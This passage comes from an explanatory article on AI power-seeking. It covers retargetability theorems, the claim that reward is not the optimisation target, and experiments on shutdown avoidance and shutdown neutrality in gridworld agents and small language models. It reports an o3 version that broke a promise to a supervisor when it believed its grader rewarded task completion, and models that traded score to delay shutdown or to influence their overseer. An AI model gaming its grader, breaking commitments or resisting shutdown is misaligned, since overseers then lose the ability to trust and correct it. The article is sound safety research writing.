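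One of its experiments adds a resource, which Harris's mazes lack. Part of a 5x5 grid is closed to the agent unless it carries a key, which lies in a cell at the edge. A policy that maximises empowerment fetches the key and then walks to the centre. Being at the centre is no longer enough, because an agent without the key can't enter the closed cells. The agent's goal here is empowerment itself, so the experiment doesn't measure how many agents with other goals would fetch the key. One could measure that by sampling reward functions on the same grid and counting the optimal policies that pick up the key.

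The closest successor on conflict between agents is *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which introduces a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid. In each one, an assistant's task is to help a user while a bystander shares the grid. The user and the bystander each follow a standard path-planning method to their own goal and earn a reward of 1 on arrival, after which that goal moves to another open cell. Only the assistant learns, and the software tracks each agent's empowerment during training by sampling many possible continuations.

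The assistant's objective is chosen deliberately, so these gridworlds can't show what most random goals would lead to, but they avoid the main weakness of the two-agent maze. The user and the bystander are each rewarded for reaching their own goals, so a step by the assistant doesn't reshuffle anyone's rewards. If the bystander ends up with less control, the assistant must have changed what the bystander can do.

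## How learning by trial and error changes the prediction

Unlike the exactly solved agents in the theorems and in Harris's mazes, a learner can't pursue an outcome it has never encountered, however high the reward. Shutdown is often easy to find, while the outcomes that make survival worthwhile may take thousands of well-chosen moves to reach. A learner may therefore learn to shut down under many reward functions for which an optimal agent would stay alive.

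### Retargeting a training process

Turner and Tadepalli deal with learning by treating the whole training process as one decision procedure. Its input is a reward function R and its output is a policy. Exploration involves chance, so the same R can give different policies on different runs. Let P(A | R) be the probability that training on R produces an agent that ends up somewhere in the set of outcomes A. The process is retargetable from A to B if some permutation φ of the rewards satisfies this condition for every R:

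if P(A | R) > P(B | R), then P(A | φR) < P(B | φR)

Whenever training favours A, one fixed rearrangement of the rewards makes it favour B. By the pairing argument from the Pac-Man table, at least as many versions in every orbit favour B as favour A. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same version twice, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A.

The condition doesn't require optimality, so a mediocre learner can meet it. But the conclusion is weaker, because a reward function counts as favouring survival whether 51% or 100% of training runs end in survival.

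The simplest learner that Turner and Tadepalli analyse is a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly from the same set of options. Here the options are the five possible first moves in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge (up, down, left, right and jump), each with a fixed but unknown reward. On most trials the algorithm takes the move with the highest estimated reward, but occasionally it picks one at random. After a set number of trials, it settles on the move with the highest estimate.

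Random exploration brings the bandit close to the optimum fairly quickly. If it picks at random on 10% of trials, each move has at least a 2% chance of being chosen on any trial. The chance that it has never tried a given move is at most 13% after 100 trials (0.98¹⁰⁰) and 0.2% after 300. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the bandit is retargetable in four ways from "down" to the other moves, so at least four times as many versions of any reward function favour one of the other moves as favour "down". This is the same ratio as for a perfect maximiser.

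The bandit's symmetry seems to matter more than how well it eventually learns. It is as likely to overlook "jump" as "down", so swapping the rewards of two moves also swaps their chances of being chosen. Even a bandit that stops after a few trials treats all five moves alike. Poor exploration only undermines a prediction based on counting outcomes if some outcomes are harder to find than others, which is the case in most games.

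The prediction also depends on whether rewards attach to moves or to the situations they lead to. Suppose the player dies unless the first move is "down". For most reward functions, a procedure that responds only to the rewards of moves will choose one of the other four moves, and the player will die. A procedure that responds to where the player ends up will mostly choose "down", because nearly every later situation comes after that move. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability through the rewards of moves less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

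For a similar reason, an agent that picks a final outcome at random behaves differently from one that moves at random. The difference is like that between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A driver with a random destination needs working brakes and a full tank, and so is likely to look after both.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent playing the full game leaves the first room. They let the reward depend only on what the screen shows at step 1,000. If each possible screen has its own reward, an optimal agent leaves the room under the great majority of reward functions, because the different rooms, scores and collections of items make far more screens possible outside the room than inside it.

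The paper then covers learning algorithms and a more realistic reward, a weighted sum of the items the player holds at the end. Each of the four kinds of item has its own weight, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key.

DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that DeepMind published in 2015, never learned to leave the first room. A sword in another room can't influence training if the agent never gets there, however large its reward. No choice of the four weights makes DQN leave, so DQN isn't retargetable away from the first room. An optimal agent would leave under most of the same reward functions.

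Turner and Tadepalli also consider an imaginary algorithm that can explore three more rooms. In the first room it can collect a key, and further on it can collect a sword. They assume that all the weights are positive and different. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, since otherwise the agent would have fetched the sword. Swapping the two weights then makes the sword worth more, and the agent leaves. (An agent that could reliably carry out the best plan would take both items, and so would leave for any positive weights.)

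The assumption of positive weights matters because if every item had a negative weight, an agent would do best to finish with nothing. It could do that without leaving the room, and swapping the weights would not change this.

Go-Explore, published in 2021, explores much better than DQN. It stores promising situations and returns to them to explore further, and it solved the game. Turner and Tadepalli expect that changing the weights would redirect it from one set of items to another, including sets far from the first room. However, they analyzed known algorithms and did no new training. They took DQN's failure and Go-Explore's success from earlier work, and they write only that Go-Explore is "probably" good at exploring with this kind of reward.

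They conjecture from this contrast that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable. People value a training method because it can produce an agent for whatever task they choose, which requires the reward function to strongly influence what the agent does. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 in the initial state and 0 elsewhere, so any reasonable algorithm learns to stand still. If the reward is moved to the end of the game, a weak algorithm still doesn't learn to go anywhere, while a strong one has to learn to survive the whole temple.

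Turner has illustrated the same idea with Minecraft. If the reward is for standing in one patch of an enormous map, weak learners will wander around near the start, wherever the patch is. He expects that for most patches, more capable learners would first tame a horse, because it helps in reaching nearly every destination once an agent has learned to ride it.

On this view, the agents of 2022 posed no risk of resisting their designers because they could not learn the long sequences of actions that resistance would take. Turner and Tadepalli predict that this protection will disappear as training improves. Their argument is plausible for outcomes that are hard to reach, but a lack of skill can also make an agent avoid shutdown. If the off switch is behind a locked door that the agent never learns to open, the agent will avoid shutdown under every reward function, including those for which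 shutdown is best.

### An example with ten outcomes

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how much uneven exploration can change the count. An agent can end up in shutdown or in any of nine distant outcomes, and the ten rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. During training the agent always tries shutdown, as a beginner at Pac-Man eventually runs into a ghost. It finds each of the other nine outcomes with probability q, independently of the others and of their rewards, and finally adopts the highest-reward outcome it has found.

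An optimal agent chooses shutdown only if shutdown has the highest of the ten rewards, so it avoids shutdown for 90% of reward functions. The learner may also choose shutdown when something better exists. If shutdown ranks r-th out of ten, there are r − 1 better outcomes, and the learner settles for shutdown only if it has missed them all, which has probability (1 − q)^(r − 1). All ten ranks are equally likely, so we average over them:

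P(shutdown) = (1/10) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)⁹]

The sum in brackets is a geometric series equal to (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰) / q, which gives

P(shutdown) = (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰) / (10q)

At q = 0.5 this is 20%, so learners avoid shutdown about 80% of the time, not far below the rate for optimal agents. At q = 0.1 it is 65%, so only 35% of learners avoid shutdown.

The theorem about retargetable training concerns a different number, the share of reward functions for which avoidance is more likely than shutdown. If q = 0.1 and shutdown ranks seventh of the 10 outcomes, the learner misses all six better outcomes with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so shutdown is more likely. If shutdown ranks eighth, the probability falls to 0.9⁷ = 0.48, and avoidance is slightly more likely. Avoidance is therefore more likely for only 3 of shutdown's 10 possible ranks. In every orbit, shutdown is more likely for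 seven tenths of the reward functions, so no permutation can pair each of these with a different one from the remaining three tenths. The training process is therefore not retargetable from shutdown to the other outcomes, and the theorem does not apply.

This happens because the agent always finds shutdown and rarely finds anything else. If it found shutdown with probability q, as it does every other outcome, and chose at random when it found nothing, it would end up in shutdown one time in ten, whatever the value of q.

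Treating the nine discoveries as independent also overstates how often the learner avoids shutdown. Powerful positions are often gateways, like the exit from the first room, and an agent that never gets through one can't discover the outcomes behind it. Suppose all nine outcomes lie behind one door, which the learner finds with probability q. It then avoids shutdown with probability 0.9q, which is 45% at q = 0.5 and 9% at q = 0.1. A weak learner can therefore be least likely to seek power in the situations where an optimal agent gains most from it.

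### How long the tendency takes to appear

More training raises q. Suppose that in each training episode the agent has one chance in a thousand of discovering any given distant outcome, again independently. After T episodes, q is 1 − 0.999ᵀ, and the example gives these results:

| Training episodes | q | Learners that avoid shutdown | Ranks of shutdown for which avoidance is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
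| 105 | 0.10 | 35% | 3 of 10 |
| 174 | 0.16 | 48% | 6 of 10 |
| 700 | 0.50 | 80% | 9 of 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 | 89% | 9 of 10 |
| No limit | 1 | 90% | 9 of 10 |

Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, yet after 174 episodes slightly more than half of the learners end up shut down. Learners choose shutdown nearly every time when it ranks high, but they avoid it less consistently when it ranks low.

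Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but have not proved, that more generally, if a procedure converges to one with a power-seeking tendency, it will have the same tendency after some finite time under fairly mild conditions. Their example is value iteration, which eventually finds an optimal policy. They also expect the effect of random starting values to disappear over time.

An orbit contains finitely many reward functions. If there are no ties, the procedure eventually favours the same side as its limit does for each of them, and the tendency holds once this has happened for all of them. In the four-cell world, value iteration favoured the same side as its limit after three sweeps. Ties are harder to handle because a procedure can approach a tie from either side. There may also be no single length of training that is enough for all orbits, because two rewards can be arbitrarily close together.

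Even a proof about optimal policies would not show that training approaches an optimal policy. Q-learning with a table of estimates does so if it tries every action in every state often enough. Large neural networks have no such guarantee, and they can get stuck in suboptimal behavior that further training doesn't correct.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The learner in the ten-outcome example compares the outcomes it has found and picks the one with the highest reward. Turner came to doubt that trained networks do anything like this. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward changes a network by strengthening whatever the network has just done, and that this need not produce an agent that pursues reward.

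A policy-gradient method, a common way to train networks, illustrates his point. Suppose a network is equally likely to go left or right, and it goes left and receives a reward of 0.6. The training program then makes going left more likely by adjusting the network's weights in proportion to the reward. In the standard formula for two actions, with a step size of 1, the probability of going left rises from 50% to 65%. A reward of 1 would have raised it to 73%.

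The reward only determines the size of the adjustment. The network need not receive the reward as an input or contain an estimate of it. If someone changes the reward function afterwards and stops training, the network keeps going left. Value iteration with the new rewards would immediately give a new policy. Q-learning lies between the two because the agent acts on predictions of future reward. Turner's argument therefore applies less directly to it.

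The theorems count reward functions, which is equivalent to counting agents' goals only if each agent adopts its reward function as its goal. A network could instead learn habits that happened to score well, or a goal that went along with high reward during training. An agent with only habits might walk past an off switch or into it without comparing the futures that would follow.

Turner has since applied this criticism to his own work. In May 2023 he added a note to his introduction to the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought its description of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning was so unrealistic that it would harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed the 2022 essay.

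Turner was less critical of his later work with Tadepalli, which he said treated reward functions more realistically. It treats the reward function as a setting of the training process, and its theorem concerns the kind of agent that training produces. The objection doesn't apply to this version, because the agent doesn't have to want reward, or anything else, as long as rearranging the rewards redirects its behaviour. But someone still has to show that a given training process meets that condition, and nobody can do this by algebra for a large network. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into capable agents, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

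### The exchange with Ngo

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised related doubts in an online exchange with Turner. He agreed that an intelligent agent that could plan but had no goals yet would probably develop strong instrumental goals if trained on a random reward function. But he thought a randomly initialised network would more likely get stuck in a poor policy early on and never form anything that could be called a goal. He also argued that because people choose the rewards throughout the period when a system becomes intelligent, they may be able to produce capable agents that never think about large-scale power.

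More broadly, Ngo thought optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. An optimal policy for a complicated world is like a cheat sheet with the right answer to every situation, and having one is not the same as being skilled. By this standard, the ideal human would be born knowing an unlimited amount. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, yet he could confidently say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

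Turner replied that researchers often use algorithms that approach the optimal policy in simple cases, so anyone whose safety plan would fail under that policy should have a strong explanation of why training won't reach it. Ngo answered that the proofs do not cover the networks people use. Turner also defended the theorems as a simplified first step, because behaviour is harder to analyse near the optimum than at it.

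His best reply was that people can usually think of a better plan than dying for a randomly drawn reward function, so an agent cleverer than people should be able to think of one too. He compared this to chess, where he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game but was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. The argument requires only that the agent plan decently. In the ten-outcome example, learners that find just half of the alternatives avoid shutdown 80% of the time. But the argument also assumes that the agent judges plans by their results, and Ngo's point was that training might not produce such an agent.

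Turner later conceded most of the dispute, writing that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function, whatever reward function their designers used. Applying the theorems to such agents seems right, but the important unknown is then the distribution of goals that agents learn, and a uniform draw over reward functions is a poor guide to it.

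### Evidence that training can instil reward-seeking

A network that learns about its own training could still come to pursue high scores deliberately, and its behaviour would then follow the reward function much more closely than habits would. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and related behaviour.

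Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" to mean that a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, because a model behaves the same way whichever of the two it pursues. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed.

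They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

grader gap = (how often style f appears when the grader prefers f and users prefer its opposite) − (how often f appears when the preferences are reversed)

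The opposing preference is essential because, in preliminary tests with documents about only one party, a model whose goal was to please someone else often inferred that this person shared the preference. The experiment has the same structure as a test of retargetability, but it swaps the model's beliefs about reward instead of the reward function used in training.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps favoured the intended party each time. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat its grader. Its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

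The main experiment tracked a version of OpenAI's o3 model through capabilities training that included no safety training. On harmless choices of coding style, later versions followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to everyone.

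A harder test involved honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain restricted tool, and then found that it could not complete the task without it. The longer account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
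|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any of the documents. It stopped almost completely when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty therefore depended on what it thought would score well, even though the behavior looks good in a test.

Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Højmark and colleagues subtract one condition from the other partly to remove such effects, but they can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. Their conclusions cover only the kinds of task they tested, and the trend was stronger in some than in others.

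*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, early December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo went through a different training run, so both results can be correct, but reinforcement learning evidently does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

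Both findings fit Turner's essay, which denied only that reward must become the goal. But the o3 result makes the essay less reassuring, because an agent that pursues whatever it believes its grader rewards can be redirected without retraining, and its reward function is once again a useful guide to its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may seek a grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or keeping its options open. Their measure cannot distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake.

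### Which strategies training favours

If reward-seeking appears in some runs and not in others, something about the training must explain the difference. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, sets out a mathematical framework that uses measurable quantities to describe the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

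Suppose a training run has 1,000 episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there has 1,000 chances to be reinforced. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick has only ten chances, but a general strategy such as "work out what the grader wants and do that" still has 1,000.

*Physics of RL* explores the same hypothesis in a toy model that starts with a small probability of reasoning about reward. In this toy model, such reasoning can take over even from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough. The lower the probability, the more variety is needed, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

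Trial-and-error learning can't produce a behavior whose starting probability is zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success, or here with reward. Suppose a model gives ten equally likely answers, five of which earn a reward, and the only two sarcastic answers are among those five. If training keeps only the rewarded answers, the share of sarcastic answers doubles from 20% to 40%, even though nobody rewarded sarcasm itself. If none of the ten is sarcastic, the share stays at zero. In simulations with a small table of actions, traits rose or fell with their correlation to reward as the equation predicts, and a trait that no action displayed could not change.

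DQN is in that situation in the first room. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the point to motives as well as places, since exploration also determines which motives the reward function evaluates. A language model begins reinforcement learning with a wide range of behaviour learned from human text, including reasoning about tests and examiners. It is therefore much less confined at the start than DQN was, which weakens an argument that relies on learners never finding the better options.

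Training could also favour general targets other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motives would fit the training process equally well, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. Staying alive and keeping options open also work across environments, so varied training might reinforce them directly. An agent could then avoid shutdown out of a general habit, without having worked out that doing so helps achieve most goals.

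## Experiments with trained agents

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the theorems on trained agents. Such a test would mean sampling several hundred reward functions for the same small world, training an agent on each by trial and error, and counting how many of the agents avoid shutdown. The closest experiments either train agents on hand-chosen rewards or use random rewards for another purpose.

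### What a direct test would involve

To separate the effect of the environment from failures of learning, the study would have to compute the optimal policy for each reward function as well as train agents on it. A trained agent may shut down because it never found the rewards that made survival worthwhile, or survive because it never found the shutdown switch. An 80% survival rate in two studies could result from quite different mixtures of these errors. Each reward function would also need several training runs, since luck in exploration can change the outcome.

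*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) has most of the elements of an experiment on power-seeking in trained agents with random rewards, although it built its populations of gridworld agents for another neural network to observe and predict. Some of the agents had randomly drawn rewards for four objects, but they planned their routes by value iteration. Others learned by deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a neural network, but the researchers set their rewards by hand. Each learning agent earned 1 for a subgoal object, 1 for its preferred object and nothing for the others, and lost 0.005 for every move.

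The researchers then quadrupled the population of trained agents by relabelling the objects in each agent's observations, so that a copy of an agent that went for one object went for another. This produces something like an orbit of reward functions without further training. But the copies behave identically apart from the labels, so they can't show whether training has the same effect for every kind of object, since some kinds may be harder to learn about than others. Consuming any of the four objects also ended the episode, so no agent could collect its preferred object and carry on.

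*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar, presents a proof, not the missing experimental study its title suggests. The proof works by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with the rewards of states the agent can keep revisiting, as in the n-to-1 argument.

### Agents that can delay their own shutdown

The most relevant experiments let trained agents choose how long to keep running. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses nine small gridworlds with coins of different values and a button that delays shutdown, which the agent presses by walking onto its cell. In the main example, a run ends after four moves, or after eight if the agent has pressed the button. The most valuable coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

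The agents learned through REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, using a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. Each agent started by moving in all four directions with equal probability and trained for 131,072 runs. Ten agents received the ordinary reward, the value of each coin. These agents learned to press the button nearly every time and then collect the coin worth 3. They got no reward for pressing the button or lasting longer, so they delayed shutdown only as a means to a better coin.

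In other worlds, agents with the ordinary reward did the opposite:

| Gridworld | Best coin without the button | Best coin with it | What the trained agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 2 | 3 | Pressed it |
| Spacious | 2 | 3 | Pressed it |
| Hidden Treasure | 1 | 3 | Pressed it, then took a coin worth 2 |
| Fewer For Longer | 3 | 1 | Skipped it |
| One Coin Only | 1 | 1 (the same coin) | Skipped it |
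| Equal Value | 1 | 1 (a different coin) | Skipped it |
| Around The Corner | 1 | 2 | Skipped it |

Most of these choices are easy to explain. An agent that has collected the only coin gains nothing from extra time, and discounting penalises any detour to the button. In Hidden Treasure, the coin worth 3 is far from the start, and the agents never learned to fetch it. The choice in Around The Corner is harder to explain. With γ at 0.9, as in all the worlds here except the main example, a coin worth 2 yields a higher discounted return than a coin worth 1 unless it takes at least seven more steps to reach. The agents may have taken the smaller coin because the larger one was too far away, or because they learned a poor policy.

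The table supports the idea that trained agents delay shutdown when the delay gets them something. It shows no sign of a general tendency to stay on, and in four of the eight additional worlds the ordinary agents consistently let the run end on time. The table can't tell us how often agents trained on random rewards would avoid shutdown, because Thornley and colleagues chose the coin values and layouts for variety.

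One of their experiments draws a reward at random. In a gridworld with two coins, one coin is always worth 1, and they sampled the other coin's value between 0.01 and 100, evenly on a logarithmic scale. For each value they trained ten agents with the ordinary reward. The sampled coin is equally likely to be worth more or less than 1. If each coin belongs to one of the two run lengths, optimal agents would choose the longer run for half of the draws, whichever run length the sampled coin belongs to. The longer run would then offer no more options than the shorter one, so the experiment would not test the theorems even if trained agents matched optimal agents perfectly.

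Turning these gridworlds into a direct test would take little work. One could put several coins within reach of the long run and few within reach of the short one, draw all their values at random, and train on the ordinary reward. With 738 reward functions, enough to estimate a share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, training each agent as long as Thornley and colleagues did would take about 97 million runs. At eight moves or fewer per run, that is less than 800 million moves in a tiny world, so the computation required should not be an obstacle.

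A test with only one learning algorithm could still mislead. Thornley and colleagues cite an experiment in which Leike and colleagues trained two agents in their off-switch gridworld. The agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist shutdown, while the one trained with Rainbow, an extension of the Q-learning system DQN, allowed it. Both agents had the same reward function, so the difference came from their learning algorithms.

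### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley and colleagues ran these experiments mainly to test an alternative reward. They want an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

Their method is called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, and the reward for a coin shrinks if the agent has often chosen the current run length before:

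reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. N is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent's first four runs were all short. On the fifth run, the best coin earns a reward of 0.9² = 0.81 if the run is short again and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it is long. Dividing by m makes a coin worth 2 in a short run count as much as a coin worth 3 in a long run, if each is the best available at that length.

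The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove this for any series of more than one run. In an ordinary MDP, random choice never beats always taking a best action, but it can under DReST because the reward depends on a history that the agent can't observe. For the same reason, the theorems that permute rewards among states don't apply to DReST.

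They score an agent on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which for two lengths is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the main example, agents with the ordinary reward finished with an average neutrality of 0.20 and a usefulness of 0.94, while DReST agents finished with a neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90. A neutrality of 0.20 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time.

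The usefulness measure doesn't count what an agent loses by making a short run. A perfect DReST agent takes the coin worth 2 half the time and the coin worth 3 half the time, for an average of 2.5, but it scores the maximum of 1, the same as an agent that always gets 3. Thornley and colleagues chose this on purpose, since rewarding the total would push agents back towards always delaying shutdown.

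Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the comparison with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, using A2C and another common policy-gradient method, PPO. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, and the results are averages over five training runs:

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
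|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were also more useful in the new worlds, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. Agents with the ordinary reward did better in the training worlds, so the researchers suspect that choosing randomly between lengths kept the DReST agents from fitting those worlds too closely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the DReST agents as near-optimal on both measures, which fits the neutrality of 0.99 in the single gridworld better than the figures of about 0.75 here. A coin that landed on the same side 79% of the time would have a neutrality of 0.75.

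Neutrality measures how consistently an agent chooses one length, whichever length that is. An agent scores zero if it always presses the button in a given world, and also if it never does. So the zeros in the table don't prove that ordinary training makes agents avoid shutdown, and these numbers don't include a survival rate either.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose its run length at random would not also resist shutdown at random. Outside a gridworld, nearly every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and resisting shutdown uses up time or resources to change those chances. An agent willing to choose randomly between two outcomes would have no good reason to use resources to make one of them more likely. Their proof needs additional assumptions about how advanced agents behave, and they call part of the argument speculative.

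*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of the project by Cullen and colleagues, tests this in two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test prompts let the model give up some of its score to make a longer run more likely. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a short run scores 2, a long run scores 10 and both are equally likely, for an average of 6. The model could give up one point, whatever the run's length, to raise the chance of a long run to 90%. This would raise the average to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. A model that maximises its expected score makes this trade. A neutral model doesn't, because it would score less at either length.

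After DReST training, the average probability that Qwen chose to influence shutdown fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's fell from 42% to 23%. The training prompts had offered only outcomes that were certain, so the models extended what they had learned to a new kind of choice. But the theory predicts that a neutral agent never gives anything up to influence shutdown, and these models still did so fairly often.

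Control prompts suggest that Llama had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown rather than to be neutral. It became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths, in which case a neutral agent should be willing to do it. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could gain by influencing its human overseer, and DReST lowered the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%. These experiments did not use random reward functions, but they show that ordinary objectives can give language models a reason to influence shutdown and that training can weaken the tendency.

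### Learned values for random goals

Research on attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses random reward functions to make agents more cautious about side effects. Turner gives the example of a factory robot whose designers made a mistake in its reward function. They can correct the mistake later, but the robot may already have broken expensive equipment. If they could stop the robot from making large irreversible changes, the correction would still be useful.

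AUP subtracts Turner's penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve other goals, or side goals. In simplified form,

penalty = the average over side goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

Each side goal is a separate reward function, and Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of how well it could achieve that goal if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. The agent never pursues the side goals.

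The method still works when the side goals are entirely random, which Turner calls surprising because random rewards contain no information about what the designers wanted. The four-cell world helps explain why it works. With uniform rewards, stepping onto the switch cuts a far-sighted agent's POWER from about 0.8 to 0.5, so its ability to serve a random side goal falls by 0.3 on average. Stepping into the corridor barely reduces its POWER, because the agent can walk back.

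A single random goal would miss the loss one time in four, when the switch has the highest reward. The chance that five random goals all miss it is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. Paint on a factory floor similarly interferes with many different goals that involve keeping the floor clean. One can notice that an action interferes with most goals without knowing which goal is right.

Two papers from 2020, which became the first two chapters of Turner's thesis, tested AUP with trained agents. In small gridworlds, agents trained with AUP behaved cautiously and preserved their options while still doing their task. The second paper used SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by fixed rules. Turner reports that AUP worked there too, with little overhead and without hurting performance on the intended task.

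The theorems concern optimal values, which a learner never has exactly. For AUP to work, the agents' learned values, like optimal ones, must have changed more when an action closed off many possibilities than when it closed off few. AUP's success is therefore evidence that agents can learn this structure by trial and error, at least well enough for it to steer an agent.

It is much weaker evidence about what agents with random goals would do. A designer chose each AUP agent's single task, and the random rewards affected the agent only through the penalty. Measuring a survival rate would require letting a separate agent act on the estimates for each side goal and counting how many walked onto the switch. Those agents might do badly, because the estimates come from experience that the original agent gathered while doing something else.

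The penalty also applies to gains. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off, so that doing nothing leads to shutdown. Disabling the switch would increase the agent's ability to achieve most side goals, and the formula above penalizes that increase just as it would a loss. The penalty can therefore discourage the agent from resisting shutdown, even though it is based on the same quantity that makes survival attractive to an agent with an unknown goal. How well this works depends on what the designers count as doing nothing.

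### Survival without a useful reward

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything for itself. Some agents trained this way stay "alive" under almost any reward function, for a reason that has little to do with the value of keeping options open. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after replacing the rewards in the recordings. They used all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with the opposite sign.

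The true reward is for hopping forward quickly without falling. Surprisingly, the agents trained on altered rewards often hopped better than whatever had produced the recordings, and better than agents that copied the recorded actions. In some cases they did better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the altered rewards encouraged that. Li and colleagues saw similar effects with five learning algorithms on dozens of datasets.

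They explain the result by pessimism, a standard feature of these algorithms. An offline learner can badly overestimate an action that the recordings don't include, and it can't try the action to correct the estimate. The algorithms therefore lower their value estimates for unfamiliar actions and situations. One way is to subtract a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the recordings. An action recorded 100 times gets a tenth of the penalty of an action recorded once.

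For example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the learning algorithm assigns a reward of −1 to every step after the agent leaves the recorded situations. Leaving is then worth −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. Staying is worth 0 if all the recorded rewards are zero, and −5 if they have the wrong sign and average −0.5 per step. Both are better than −10, so the agent stays in either case.

The recordings determine whether this looks like good behaviour. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld containing a key and some lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava and ran to the end if it reached the key. A pessimistic learner gives the lowest value to any path that stops early, so it heads for the key. All three kinds of wrong reward produced the same policy. An agent that copied the recordings failed because it imitated individual moves without regard to where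 they led.

More formally, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem:

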